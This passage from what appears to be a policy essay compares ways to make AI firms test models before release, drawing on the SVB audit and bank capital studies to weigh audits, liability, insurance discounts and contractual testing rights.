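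An outside auditor can examine more than one customer's concerns, but the audit's value depends on its scope and on who pays for it. Silicon Valley Bank, which KPMG audited, published its last annual report 14 days before it collapsed. The report omitted a measure of interest-rate risk that the bank had disclosed for a decade. Bloomberg Law's *SVB's 10-K omitted voluntary risk metric it had used for a decade* notes that the bank gave no explanation and that KPMG said nothing about the change. The disclosure was voluntary, so KPMG may not have had to object. Similarly, a firm that hires an auditor to check its AI policies could get a clean report without anyone having tested the model. The firm should ask the auditor to choose the prompts, test both versions and report every result to the board.

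Liability can give a firm a financial reason to prevent harm. But harm from a safety regression is often hard to trace to the model, because a person who used it to forge a payslip, for example, is unlikely to reveal that. If a harmful answer causes a loss of $50,000 but only one victim in 50 traces it to the model and wins in court, the firm expects to pay $1,000 per harmful answer. It will then spend too little on testing unless courts award much more than the loss.

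The study of trading risk suggests another weakness, that the threat of a later penalty may not deter a firm that is short of money now. Begley and colleagues explain the banks' behavior as a choice between saving scarce capital now and risking a higher requirement later, and the banks that were shortest of capital took the most risk. A start-up with six months of cash may similarly release an untested model because, by the time anyone sues, it will either have grown enough to pay or have closed.

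Insurance could bring some of that later cost forward. If an insurer thinks a firm has a 1% chance each year of a $5 million claim, the expected cost is $50,000 a year. If a before-and-after safety test with a pass rule would halve that chance, the insurer could offer the firm a discount of up to $25,000 for running one, which might pay for the test. The insurer would also have a reason to check that the firm had run it properly.

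This works only if the insurer can estimate both numbers, which would require many past claims. Without those claims, it may charge every firm the same price or exclude AI from the policy, and then the discount disappears. An insurer also cares only about losses it would have to cover, so it would have little interest in fraud that nobody traces to the model.

A firm can combine these substitutes by giving its largest customer or an auditor a contractual right to test the model and stop a release. But unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, the firm can usually end the arrangement when the contract expires.
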